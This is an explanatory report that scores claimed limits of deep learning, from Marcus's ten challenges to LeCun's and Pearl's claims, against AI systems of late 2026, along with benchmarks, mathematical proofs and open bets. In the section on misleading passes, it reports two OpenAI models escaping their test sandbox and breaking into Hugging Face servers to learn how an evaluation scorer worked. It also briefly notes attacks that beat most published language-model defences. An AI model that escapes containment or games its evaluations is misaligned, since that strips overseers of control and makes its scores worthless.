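# Claimed limits of deep learning that still hold at the end of 2026

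## What counts as a limit, and as overturning one

Deep learning is a method of building computer programs whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules that a programmer writes down. Chatbots, image generators and machine translation all rest on it, as does nearly everything else that people now call artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2018, critics of deep learning and some of the people who build it have named things they say it cannot do, such as learn a job while doing it or cope with a situation unlike its training data. This report calls such a statement a limit claim. Many limit claims have since failed, and others have held. It is hard to tell which are which because people often disagree about which system a claim covers and what would count as overturning it.

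### Networks, models and agents

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose input is a list of numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph or codes for pieces of text. It is made up of layers, and a "deep" network has many of them. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum and passes the results to the next layer. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights.

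Training sets the weights, which start out random. A training program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this over a very large amount of data. When training ends, the weights normally stay fixed, so conversations with users don't change them. Companies sometimes train their models further, but they release the result as a new version.

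A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. It writes by predicting one token, adding it to the text and running again on the longer text. Its context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists a window of 1,000,000 tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. Text that drops out of the window no longer affects the output unless other software has stored it.

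A model trained only to predict human text learns to imitate it. To get beyond imitation, developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of output more likely. The method works best on checkable tasks, where a program can quickly test success. For example, a computer can run code against tests or compare a sum with its correct value, so it can score millions of attempts without anyone reading them. Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer, owe much to this technique. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, published in December 2026, places them "at the core of AI capability improvements for the last two years". A business plan can't be scored automatically in this way. Developers can use human ratings or a second model as the judge, but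 people are slow and both kinds of judge make mistakes.

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a model that acts over many steps through tools such as a code interpreter or a web browser. It needs a scaffold (also called a harness), which is ordinary software that finds requests in the model's output, such as to run a program or open a page, and carries them out. The scaffold then adds the result to the context window and calls the model again. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the budget runs out. Many scaffolds also let the model keep notes in files, so that information outlasts the context window.

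### One sentence, two systems

Whether a claimed limit is true can depend entirely on whether "deep learning" means the bare network or the network inside its scaffold. One example is the claim that a deep-learning system cannot report how Americans voted on data centres in November 2026. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) mentions that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. According to TecAdmin, Fable 5.2's knowledge ends in June 2026, so the bare network could only guess that result, and more training on older data would not help. The claim is false if the system includes a search tool, because the same network can then find the result in an article without any change to its weights.

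Both readings are reasonable. In this example the search engine does nearly all the work, so a critic can fairly object that the network has shown little. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the best-known critic of deep learning, treats networks with symbolic tools as hybrids for this sort of reason. But people at work use the whole system, not the network alone. It also matters how much of the hard part the tool does. A proof checker, for example, checks whether a proof is valid, but the model still has to find the proof.

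### Theorems, forecasts and observations

Some limit claims are theorems. The classic example, from Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969), concerns a single-layer network. It receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0 and 0 otherwise. Training sets the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b. The task is to output 1 only when exactly one input is 1. When both inputs are 0, the output must be 0, so b ≤ 0. When only one input is 1, the output must be 1, so w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b > −b ≥ 0. But when both inputs are 1, the output must be 0, which requires w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0. No values of w₁, w₂ and b satisfy all four conditions, however much data the network is trained on.

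A second layer removes the problem. This is typical of theorems about architectures, which nobody can overturn but whose assumptions may not describe the systems people use. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved a modern example for the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, a transformer of realistic numerical precision that must answer in one pass cannot solve some problems that need many successive steps. They later showed that the restriction loosens when the model may write out intermediate steps first, as reasoning models do.

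A forecast that the method will never reach some goal, or will not reach it by some date, is a weaker kind of claim. One example is from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a study hosted by Stanford University in which a panel of experts answers the same standing questions every five years. According to SVVN's *Báo cáo của Đại học Stanford*, a Vietnamese news report, the 2021 edition predicted that AI would have difficulty developing common-sense reasoning, and language models such as ChatGPT proved the prediction wrong. The forecast does look poor in hindsight, but "common-sense reasoning" is a vague phrase, and SVVN mentions no test for it. Without a test, people can still disagree about whether the forecast failed, citing either the everyday questions that models now answer or the silly mistakes they still make.

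An observation is a claim only that no present system does something. For example, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that on ClockBench, a test of reading clock faces, the top model was right 50.1% of the time and people 90.1%. Such a claim can be accurate and still go out of date within months. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counted 44 models that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had released in 2026 by 18 November, so the clock figure should be given with its date. The figure also gives no reason to think that the next model will fail. People arguing about AI very often move from an observation ("models cannot read clocks") to a forecast ("this method will never read clocks") without justifying the step.

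### The four verdicts

Every limit claim falls under one of four verdicts:

- Standing: no system meets the claim's own test.
- Narrowed: the original claim has failed, but a weaker form of it survives, for example one restricted to longer tasks or to work without supervision.
- Overturned: a system has met the test.
- Undecided: the claim has no test, or the evidence conflicts.

Each claim is judged by its own wording, and this rule applies to critics and companies alike. A critic who wrote that no model would pass a certain exam cannot say afterwards that the exam was never the point, and a company cannot overturn a claim about unsupervised work with a demonstration in which engineers stepped in. If the claim is about neural networks as such, the network has to succeed without tools, but tools are allowed if the claim is about AI or systems. If the wording is ambiguous, each reading needs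 its own verdict.

The result must also be public, and preferably produced by someone other than the developer. TecAdmin reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. That figure comes from Anthropic's own table, and TecAdmin advises readers to treat such numbers as claims, not independent tests. A developer's announcement carries more weight when outsiders can check the output itself, as with a published proof or a working program.

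### When a failure is not a limit

One genuine success refutes the claim that a system cannot do something, but no number of failures quite proves it. After twenty failures in twenty independent attempts, the true success rate could still be nearly 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The attempts may also all share a defect, such as a clumsy instruction, too little time or a missing tool. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test got out of a model and what a better setup would have got. It can be very large. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, scored 62.7% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with one scaffold and 99.9% with another, in results the ARC Prize Foundation published on the same day.

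Safeguards can also make a model look less capable than it is. TecAdmin describes Claude Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity and biology, and only organisations that Anthropic has verified can use it. A tester who sees Fable 5.2 refuse a hacking task learns about its restrictions but little about its skill.

A failed test is therefore evidence of a limit only when the elicitation gap is small. Nobody can measure the gap directly, because that would require knowing the best possible setup. But a tester can use a current model, try several scaffolds, allow generous time and repeat the attempts. If the score stops rising with more effort, it becomes more likely that the model itself is the cause of the failure.

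### When a pass is not a pass

A model's success on a test can be misleading if the questions or their answers were in its training data, because the model can then recall what it was supposed to work out. This is called contamination, and language models are prone to it because they learn from huge collections of web text, where published tests circulate freely. The simplest protection is to use questions that their makers kept private or wrote after the model's training data ended.

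SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark, or standard scored test, in which a model has to fix 500 real problems from open-source software. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress* (2026) reports that the best score rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit showing that frontier models, the most capable general models of their time, had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. That makes about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. Good programming alone can hardly explain a score near 100%, because on those problems a model has to produce the particular solution that the tests expect.

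A model can also cheat by finding a way to score without doing the task. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped the isolated environment in which OpenAI was testing them and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for publishing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, concluded in August that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the scorer worked, and less at stealing the answers. The evaluation tested hacking ability, so the break-in was evidence of that skill, but any score from such a run would be worthless.

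Even a legitimate pass on a benchmark may settle less than it seems to. A benchmark is saturated once the best systems score close to the maximum. It can then no longer rank those systems or measure their ability on anything harder than its own questions. Models can also be hard to rank at lower scores if their results are close together. In the AI Index's evaluations of tax, mortgage, corporate finance and legal work, models scored between 60 and 90%, with as little as three percentage points separating the top fifteen. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) acknowledges that AI is improving faster than the ability to measure it. If a claimed limit was tested only on a benchmark that is now saturated, the claim may be overturned as worded, but the concern behind it still needs a harder test.

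### Where systems stand at the end of 2026

The AI systems of late 2026 can do far more than most experts expected five years ago, but their abilities remain uneven. On 10 November, AI100 published its third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, written by a twelve-person panel led by Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists among the report's main findings that AI is already transforming mathematics, software development and the creative industries, "all fields that were believed to be beyond its reach". According to *AI100 Langzeitstudie untersucht, wie sich KI entwickelt hat* (idw, 2026), the panel also sees scientific research that once took years now taking months or weeks. The panel warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon the day the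 report was published, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. By Anthropic's own figures, Fable 5.2 scores 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, but 51.4% on AutomationBench, where Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 53.9%. In late November, the newsletter writer thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. A result this important needs confirmation from mathematicians as well as a newsletter report. The same issue describes AI systems as still "remarkably bad" at writing.

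The panel also claimed a limit of its own. It credits the main advances since 2021 to scaling, which means building models with ever more data and computing power, and it finds that both are running short. According to the panel's figures, reported by Infobae, developing a leading model cost about $5 million in 2021, and training one costs about $500 million in 2026. Another hundredfold increase would bring the cost to $50 billion. High-quality text is also growing scarce. The panel expects progress to come instead from better algorithms, smaller models and more computation when a model answers. But this forecast concerns only one way of improving neural networks. A reasoning model that spends longer on each answer is still deep learning, and even if the panel is right about scaling, that would not settle whether such a model can learn on the job or run a project for a week without help.

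## What skeptics have said since 2018, scored against 2026 systems

Gary Marcus's *Deep Learning* (2018) contains the fullest early list of claimed limits, with ten challenges for the systems of the day. Marcus concluded that other techniques would have to supplement deep learning on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant human-like flexibility in solving unfamiliar problems. Nine of his ten headings contain "thus far", so they are observations about 2018, and most were accurate then. The verdicts here concern whether each limit still holds at the end of 2026.

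### Marcus's ten challenges

Marcus saw several of the ten limits as forms of one weakness, which he had demonstrated in 1997 on a very small network. He trained it to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones. It then copied some even numbers it had never seen but failed on every odd one, returning 14 when given 15, for example. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the correct last digit during training was always 0, and the weights feeding that output came to produce 0 whatever the input. Nothing in the data showed that the last digit followed the same rule as the others. Marcus concluded that networks interpolate between examples and cannot extrapolate beyond them. He made the same case against language models in a later interview, Hoffmann's *‘Not on the Best Path’*.

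A copy of that little network would fail in the same way today. But a language model can use a rule stated in its context window without any change to its weights. Marcus's example was a made-up word, "schmister", for a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. People can use the word as soon as they hear the definition, but he wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition. OpenAI's 2020 paper on its language model GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, included nearly the same test. Given the definition that to "farduddle" is to jump up and down really fast, GPT-3 wrote a sensible sentence about a little sister doing "crazy farduddles". However, GPT-3 had first been trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, so the complaint about data still holds in a weaker form.

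Marcus's argument about language structure relied on experiments by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who trained networks to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. A network trained on "jump" only by itself nearly always failed on "jump twice". In 2023, Lake and Baroni reported in *Nature* that a standard transformer could combine new words about as systematically as people did, after they trained it on a long series of small tasks in which the words kept changing meaning.

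Marcus also listed everyday questions, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and said he knew of no one who had tried to answer them with deep learning. Chatbots now answer such questions routinely. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of an everyday scene. People score about 95.6%. Contamination may account for part of GPT-4's score, but it can't explain good answers to the unpublished questions that users make up.

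His evidence on transfer, the use of a skill in changed circumstances, is less dated. Robin Jia and Percy Liang had added an irrelevant sentence to reading-comprehension passages, and the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%. In October 2024, researchers at Apple added an irrelevant clause to school arithmetic problems, and some language models' scores fell by up to 65%. Those models are now two years old, so the result is a reason to retest but weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

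The skeptics' complaints about trust have held up best. In 2025, Anthropic researchers published a method for tracing a model's answer to its causes inside the network, and said it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Marcus wrote that nobody had found a robust defence against inputs designed to fool a network. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences for language models and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

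| Challenge, in Marcus's words (January 2018) | Verdict | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "data hungry" | Narrowed | GPT-3 used a new word correctly from its definition, but training still takes far more text than anyone could read |
| "limited capacity for transfer" | Narrowed | One model now writes code, translates and proves theorems, yet an irrelevant clause still upset the models of 2024 |
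| "no natural way to deal with hierarchical structure" | Overturned | Lake and Baroni's transformer of 2023 matched people at combining new words |
| "struggled with open-ended inference" | Overturned | GPT-4 came within a point of human accuracy on everyday scenes |
| "not sufficiently transparent" | Standing | Researchers can trace only a minority of answers to their causes in the network |
| "not been well integrated with prior knowledge" | Overturned | Chatbots answer the everyday questions that Marcus listed |
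| "cannot inherently distinguish causation from correlation" | Narrowed | Models trained on text answer many causal questions, but no learner can do so from passive records alone |
| "presumes a largely stable world" | Undecided | Marcus named no test; a search tool supplies new facts while the weights stay fixed |
| "answers often cannot be fully trusted" | Standing | Attackers beat most of twelve published defences in 2025 |
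| "difficult to engineer with" | Standing | No developer can guarantee how a model will behave on new data |

Marcus's last complaint was about guarantees, so the verdict on it can stand even though many companies sell products built on deep learning. He cited a 2015 talk in which the researcher Léon Bottou contrasted machine learning with aircraft engines, whose designers can build a complex system out of simpler parts with guaranteed performance. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores with two different scaffolds is a fair illustration of how far language models are from such guarantees.

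### Causation: a disputed score

The verdict on causation could be wrong in either direction. Marcus wrote that deep learning learns correlations "with no inherent representation of causality". Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for work on probabilistic and causal reasoning, told *Quanta Magazine* in May 2018 that "all the impressive achievements of deep learning amount to just curve fitting", which means finding a function that matches observed data. Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs, from lowest to highest: association (what seeing one thing tells you about another), intervention (what happens if you change something), and counterfactuals (what would have happened if something had been different). He placed deep learning on the lowest rung.

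Mathematics supports Pearl's claim up to a point. Suppose a network sees the records of many days. On half of them a dial reads "low", on half of them it rains, and low readings coincide with rain so that dial and weather agree nine days in ten. The dial could be a barometer, which responds to the weather, or the control of a rain machine, which causes the rain. The records would be the same either way. But if someone turns the dial to "low" by hand, the chance of rain is 50% with the barometer and 90% with the machine. Pearl writes this chance as P(rain | do(low)), to distinguish it from P(rain | low), the chance of rain on days when the dial is observed to read "low", which is 90% in both cases. No method can get P(rain | do(low)) from the records alone, because the records are identical. A defender of the claim could therefore score it as permanently standing.

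But the argument concerns the data, and it applies equally to a human statistician and a neural network. Language models also learn from more than a table of readings, because their training text is full of people explaining what causes what and reporting experiments. *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (Emre Kıcıman and colleagues, 2023) tested models on pairs of variables, such as altitude and temperature, by asking which one affects the other. The best method, built on GPT-4, was right 97% of the time, and GPT-4 reached 92% on a test of counterfactual questions. Pearl told *Amstat News* in 2023 that he had not considered that the training text would contain causal information. An agent can also intervene and get the experimental data that the table lacks, for example by changing one line of a program and running the tests again.

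The 97% counts against the claim, but it may partly reflect memorisation. The pairs were public before GPT-4's training, and Kıcıman and colleagues found signs that models had memorised part of the set. Zhijing Jin and colleagues avoided this problem in 2023 by replacing real variables with letters and asking what followed from a stated set of correlations. The seventeen models they tested did little better than chance. Reasoning models came later and are much better at this kind of deduction, so that result also no longer describes current systems.

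Marcus wrote that deep learning "cannot inherently distinguish" causation from correlation. This has failed as a claim about what a trained model can do, since models do tell many causes from mere correlates. It still holds as a claim about learning from passive observation, but that claim is weaker and applies to every learner. Marcus's claim is therefore scored as narrowed, as is Pearl's for the same reason. A better test of the ability would hide the variables' names, let the model choose its own experiments and compare its conclusions with those of trained scientists.

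### Famous prompts that models failed

*Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, argues that "a system trained only on form has a priori no way to learn meaning", where form means the text itself without any link to the things it is about. The paper imagines two people stranded on separate islands who talk by underwater telegraph cable, and an octopus that taps the line. The octopus learns the statistical patterns of their messages well enough to stand in for one of them. Then the other is attacked by a bear and asks what to do with the sticks at hand. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it cannot give useful advice.

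In an appendix, Bender and Koller gave the same plea about the bear to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, along with the words "Three plus five equals". GPT-2's continuations were mostly absurd. In ordinary use, current chatbots add three and five correctly and give reasonable advice about bears, so those prompts are overturned as limits. Bender and Koller could answer that the web is full of advice about bears, and that their octopus had none. That is a fair reply, but the general claim is still undecided. It has no agreed test, because a good answer can always be attributed to similar text in training. Leading models also no longer train only on form, since they learn from images and from scores that a computer assigns after running their code.

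In August 2020 Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, published a set of GPT-3's failures in *MIT Technology Review*. In the best known, someone pours a glass of cranberry juice, absent-mindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice, can't smell it because of a cold, and is very thirsty. GPT-3 continued that the person drinks it and is now dead. The article printed a selection from 157 prompts, and Davis put them all online. By the pair's own marking, GPT-3 succeeded on 71, failed on 70 and gave flawed answers on 16. The style of prompt may have lowered the score, because GPT-3 had learned to continue documents, and a story that dwells on an odd-tasting drink may well be a murder mystery in which the drinker dies.

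Scott Alexander, a blogger, reran prompts of this kind on a newer version of GPT-3 in June 2022 and got sensible answers to many that had failed. Marcus replied that new failures were easy to find and that companies could train on the published ones. He had a point about famous prompts, which now appear all over the training data, so a current model's correct answer to the juice question is weak evidence of ability. But ordinary users ask many unpublished questions of the same difficulty, and nobody now fills an article with failures this crude. The prompts are overturned as evidence of a limit. Marcus and Davis also complained that you cannot know in advance which wording will produce a wrong answer. Better answers to the 157 prompts don't settle that complaint, which is about reliability.

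Yann LeCun's example is the easiest to score because he said exactly what would never happen. LeCun shared a Turing Award for work on deep learning and was Meta's chief AI scientist when he spoke to the podcaster Lex Fridman in January 2022. He said that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves with it, but no text in the world explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Users soon posted correct answers from GPT-3.5, a text-only model from the same year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that GPT-4 handled such questions with ease. These answers overturn LeCun's claim. He was presumably right that few texts discuss pushed tables, but many describe trays, carts, boats and the things on them. His larger argument, that machines need to learn from video and action to deal with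 the physical world, does not depend on this example.

Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, reported in *The Economist* in June 2022 that he and a colleague had put nonsense questions to GPT-3. Asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, it gave 18 hours and 33 minutes. Asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast, it said toast and fruit. Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea. Within a week, rictic, a user of the forum LessWrong, published *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, which described adding a one-sentence instruction to reply "yo be real" to any question that made no sense. With the same weights, GPT-3 then rejected the nonsense, which Hofstadter thought it could not do, and still answered sensible questions.

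Current chatbots usually reject questions like these without being specifically told to. Hofstadter changed his mind in 2023, telling a podcast interviewer that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that he now feared AI would soon eclipse humanity. His alarm isn't evidence against his earlier claim, but the rerun overturns it for the questions he asked. Models can still be confidently wrong about subtler matters.

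### The claim that it cannot discover anything new

A more serious claim is that deep learning can only recombine what it has read. In March 2025 LeCun said in another podcast interview that language models have a gigantic memory but cannot invent solutions to new problems. An episode that autumn seemed to support him. An OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found them in the existing literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, had marked them open only because he didn't know of a solution. At the end of November 2025 Harmonic's model did prove one Erdős problem, number 124, in six hours. Bloom judged in Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) that it had solved the easier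 of two versions, at about the level of a competition question.

That December the mathematician Terence Tao predicted, in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, that within a few years AI would sweep through thousands of conjectures and settle a few famous ones. The sweep began within ten months, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October 2026. Many came with machine-checkable proofs in Lean, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. One manuscript presents a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that the result simplified his own work but that he did not know whether anyone understood the proof, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a *Financial Times* article. The proof was still unverified in late November, and unread manuscripts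 are weak evidence of discovery, even in large numbers.

On 26 October OpenAI published a claimed disproof of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), a working assumption of computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n on-off switches can be set to satisfy every rule on a list, where each rule involves at most three switches. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts, and the best earlier algorithms need roughly 1.31ⁿ steps. According to ETH, better algorithms can't bring that base arbitrarily close to 1. Anthropic announced a nearly identical result within hours, and GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that both proofs date from 16 October. The new algorithm still takes longer than polynomial time, so the question of whether P equals NP remains open.

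The Lean version of OpenAI's proof establishes a slightly weaker speed than the paper, but one that is still enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed ETH, are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis. Impagliazzo said in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that he would have preferred the refutation to come from a human who could explain their thinking. On 7 November, *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) described the matter as still open. The Lean check makes an ordinary mistake in the reasoning unlikely, but the reviewers have not yet given their judgement.

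Two other well-known results make poor tests of originality. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said the solution followed the same route he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been pursuing with AI tools. Others accuse OpenAI of using unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its products, which the company strongly denies. OpenAI also says its model has proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the 1,147-page proof remained with a committee of five physicists, so outsiders could not check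 it.

The Riemann hypothesis is a much better test because there was no solution to look up. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function have real part ½, which would tightly limit how irregularly the primes are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof he had developed with Anthropic's model Claude, written in about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which support the language and its main library, certified the proof as correct.

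Such a certificate requires a program to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones, and someone to make sure that the theorem is the one people care about. The second check can go wrong, as it did after OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes result. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the paper published with it, although Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution. For the Riemann proof, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026) reports that two independent tools compared the theorem with the library's existing statement of the hypothesis. Several separately written checkers then accepted the proof, and Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two of them come with formal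 proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect one. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of the checks. iXBT's *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) notes that some repeat runs were unfinished on 22 November, but those that had finished found no errors. Datta's *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (2026) reports that one team has since cut the proof to some 76,000 lines and also judged it correct.

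Alpöge divides the credit between himself and Claude in an account reproduced in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He says he had the idea of combining two approaches from a simpler setting and steered the work to a matching situation for the real problem. From there, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him, and he credits it with a specific step that he expected to astonish other mathematicians. His is the only first-hand account, and he works for the company that makes Claude. Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, calls the proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it rests on structures that people built, though the same is true of every modern proof, including those by people.

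LeCun claimed that language models cannot invent solutions to new problems, and that claim, as worded, has been overturned. He did not address whether they could work without human direction or explain their results. Humans directed the work on the Riemann proof, and James Maynard of Oxford said that no human yet fully understood it. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million prize. Other results await the same scrutiny. On 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Anthropic's proof had passed an outside machine check, with no public record yet of a full review by mathematicians.

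### Whether deep learning hit a wall

Marcus's best-known essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (*Nautilus*, March 2022), argued that more data and computing power alone would not produce AGI. Scaling laws describe how larger models get predictably better at predicting text, but Marcus considered them only regularities that might stop holding. He urged the field to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, which manipulate symbols step by step using explicit rules, as ordinary programs do.

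Marcus thinks he has been proved right. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, he pointed out in early 2025 that the latest progress had come from reasoning models, a new technique of the kind he had said the field would need. He also argued that these models supported his view. The Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its reasoning model R1 with what it called a rule-based reward system, and Marcus counted this as neurosymbolic, the term for hybrids of neural networks and symbols. By December 2025, in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, he was citing a growing number of researchers who doubted that scaling would be enough. The systems of 2026 fit his argument even better, since they write and run code, search the web and have their proofs checked in Lean. He concedes that the essay did not anticipate how well a system like OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that writes reports from web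 sources, might work.

The reply is that the networks themselves improved. Rules score R1's answers during training, but only the network runs when a user asks a question. DeepSeek reported that this sort of training raised the score of a sister model, R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 71.0% on a mathematics competition, and that gain is in the weights. Marcus's earlier usage also weakens his argument. His 2018 paper criticised DeepMind's Atari player as deep learning, even though that system too learned from a score that an ordinary program calculated. If rule-based scoring makes R1 a hybrid, the Atari player was also a hybrid.

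The International Mathematical Olympiad offers a comparison that depends less on definitions. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard with systems that worked in formal languages, including Lean. A year later a Gemini model reached gold working entirely in ordinary language, so removing the symbolic checker did not stop progress in that case. Lean's contribution to the research mathematics of 2026 is harder to judge. It allows outsiders to trust the Riemann proof, but it isn't clear from the public accounts how much its feedback helped Claude find the proof.

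The essay gets a mixed score. Its central claim, that scaling alone would fall short of AGI, remains undecided. Companies did add new training methods, which fits Marcus's prediction, but that also means nobody has tested it by scaling the old methods alone, and there is no agreed test for AGI. If the title means that networks would soon stop improving, it was wrong, and Marcus conceded in his 2024 report card that he would soften it slightly.

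### The count

Of Marcus's ten challenges, three are overturned, three are narrowed, three still stand and one is undecided. There are eight further claims, counting Bender and Koller's prompts separately from their theory and LeCun's two claims individually. Five of these are overturned, one is narrowed and two are undecided. Of all eighteen, eight are overturned, four are narrowed, three still stand and three are undecided.

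The proportions depend heavily on who picks the claims. Critics publish prompts that current models fail, often in funny ways, and developers notice these failures and fix them in later models. Models can now answer all four sets of test questions above. One correct answer was enough to refute LeCun's claim about the table, but the limits that still hold can't be refuted by a single success. Refuting the statement that a system's answers "often cannot be fully trusted", for example, would take good behaviour over a huge range of inputs, including hostile ones. Causation is also counted twice, once under Marcus and once under Pearl, and dropping either entry would remove a narrowed claim.

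Marcus's report card, *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental*, gives a very different total. He went through about twenty statements from the 2022 essay and marked none of them false. One was that few fields have been so full of hype, which no model could have refuted.

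## Wagers and dated forecasts that are still open

Marcus has also made forecasts that could cost him money. At the end of May 2022 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, wrote on Twitter that he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet $100,000 that AI in 2029 would manage no more than two of these tasks:

- watch a film and say accurately what is going on, who the characters are and what motivates them
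- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, without just gluing existing libraries together
- convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

Other people added money to Marcus's offer to bet Musk, starting with the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa, and the total reached $500,000 within about a week. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) repeated the offer in *Fortune*, but Musk did not reply. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that it would not, and the investor Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million, according to Marcus's *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI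 by the end of*. *The Wall Street Journal* asked Musk's people about the bet and got no answer, according to Marcus's *superhuman agi is not nigh*. On 31 August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage, and most of the media*, says he offered another $1 million and again got no reply.

The five tasks are therefore a public forecast by Marcus, with no opponent to hold him to the wording. In June 2024 he added that a single system must do all three of the tasks needed to win. He called this a clarification, saying that three separate systems would obviously not be general. This is a reasonable reading of "AGI", but it makes the offer harder to win than it looked in 2022.

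### The bet with Miles Brundage

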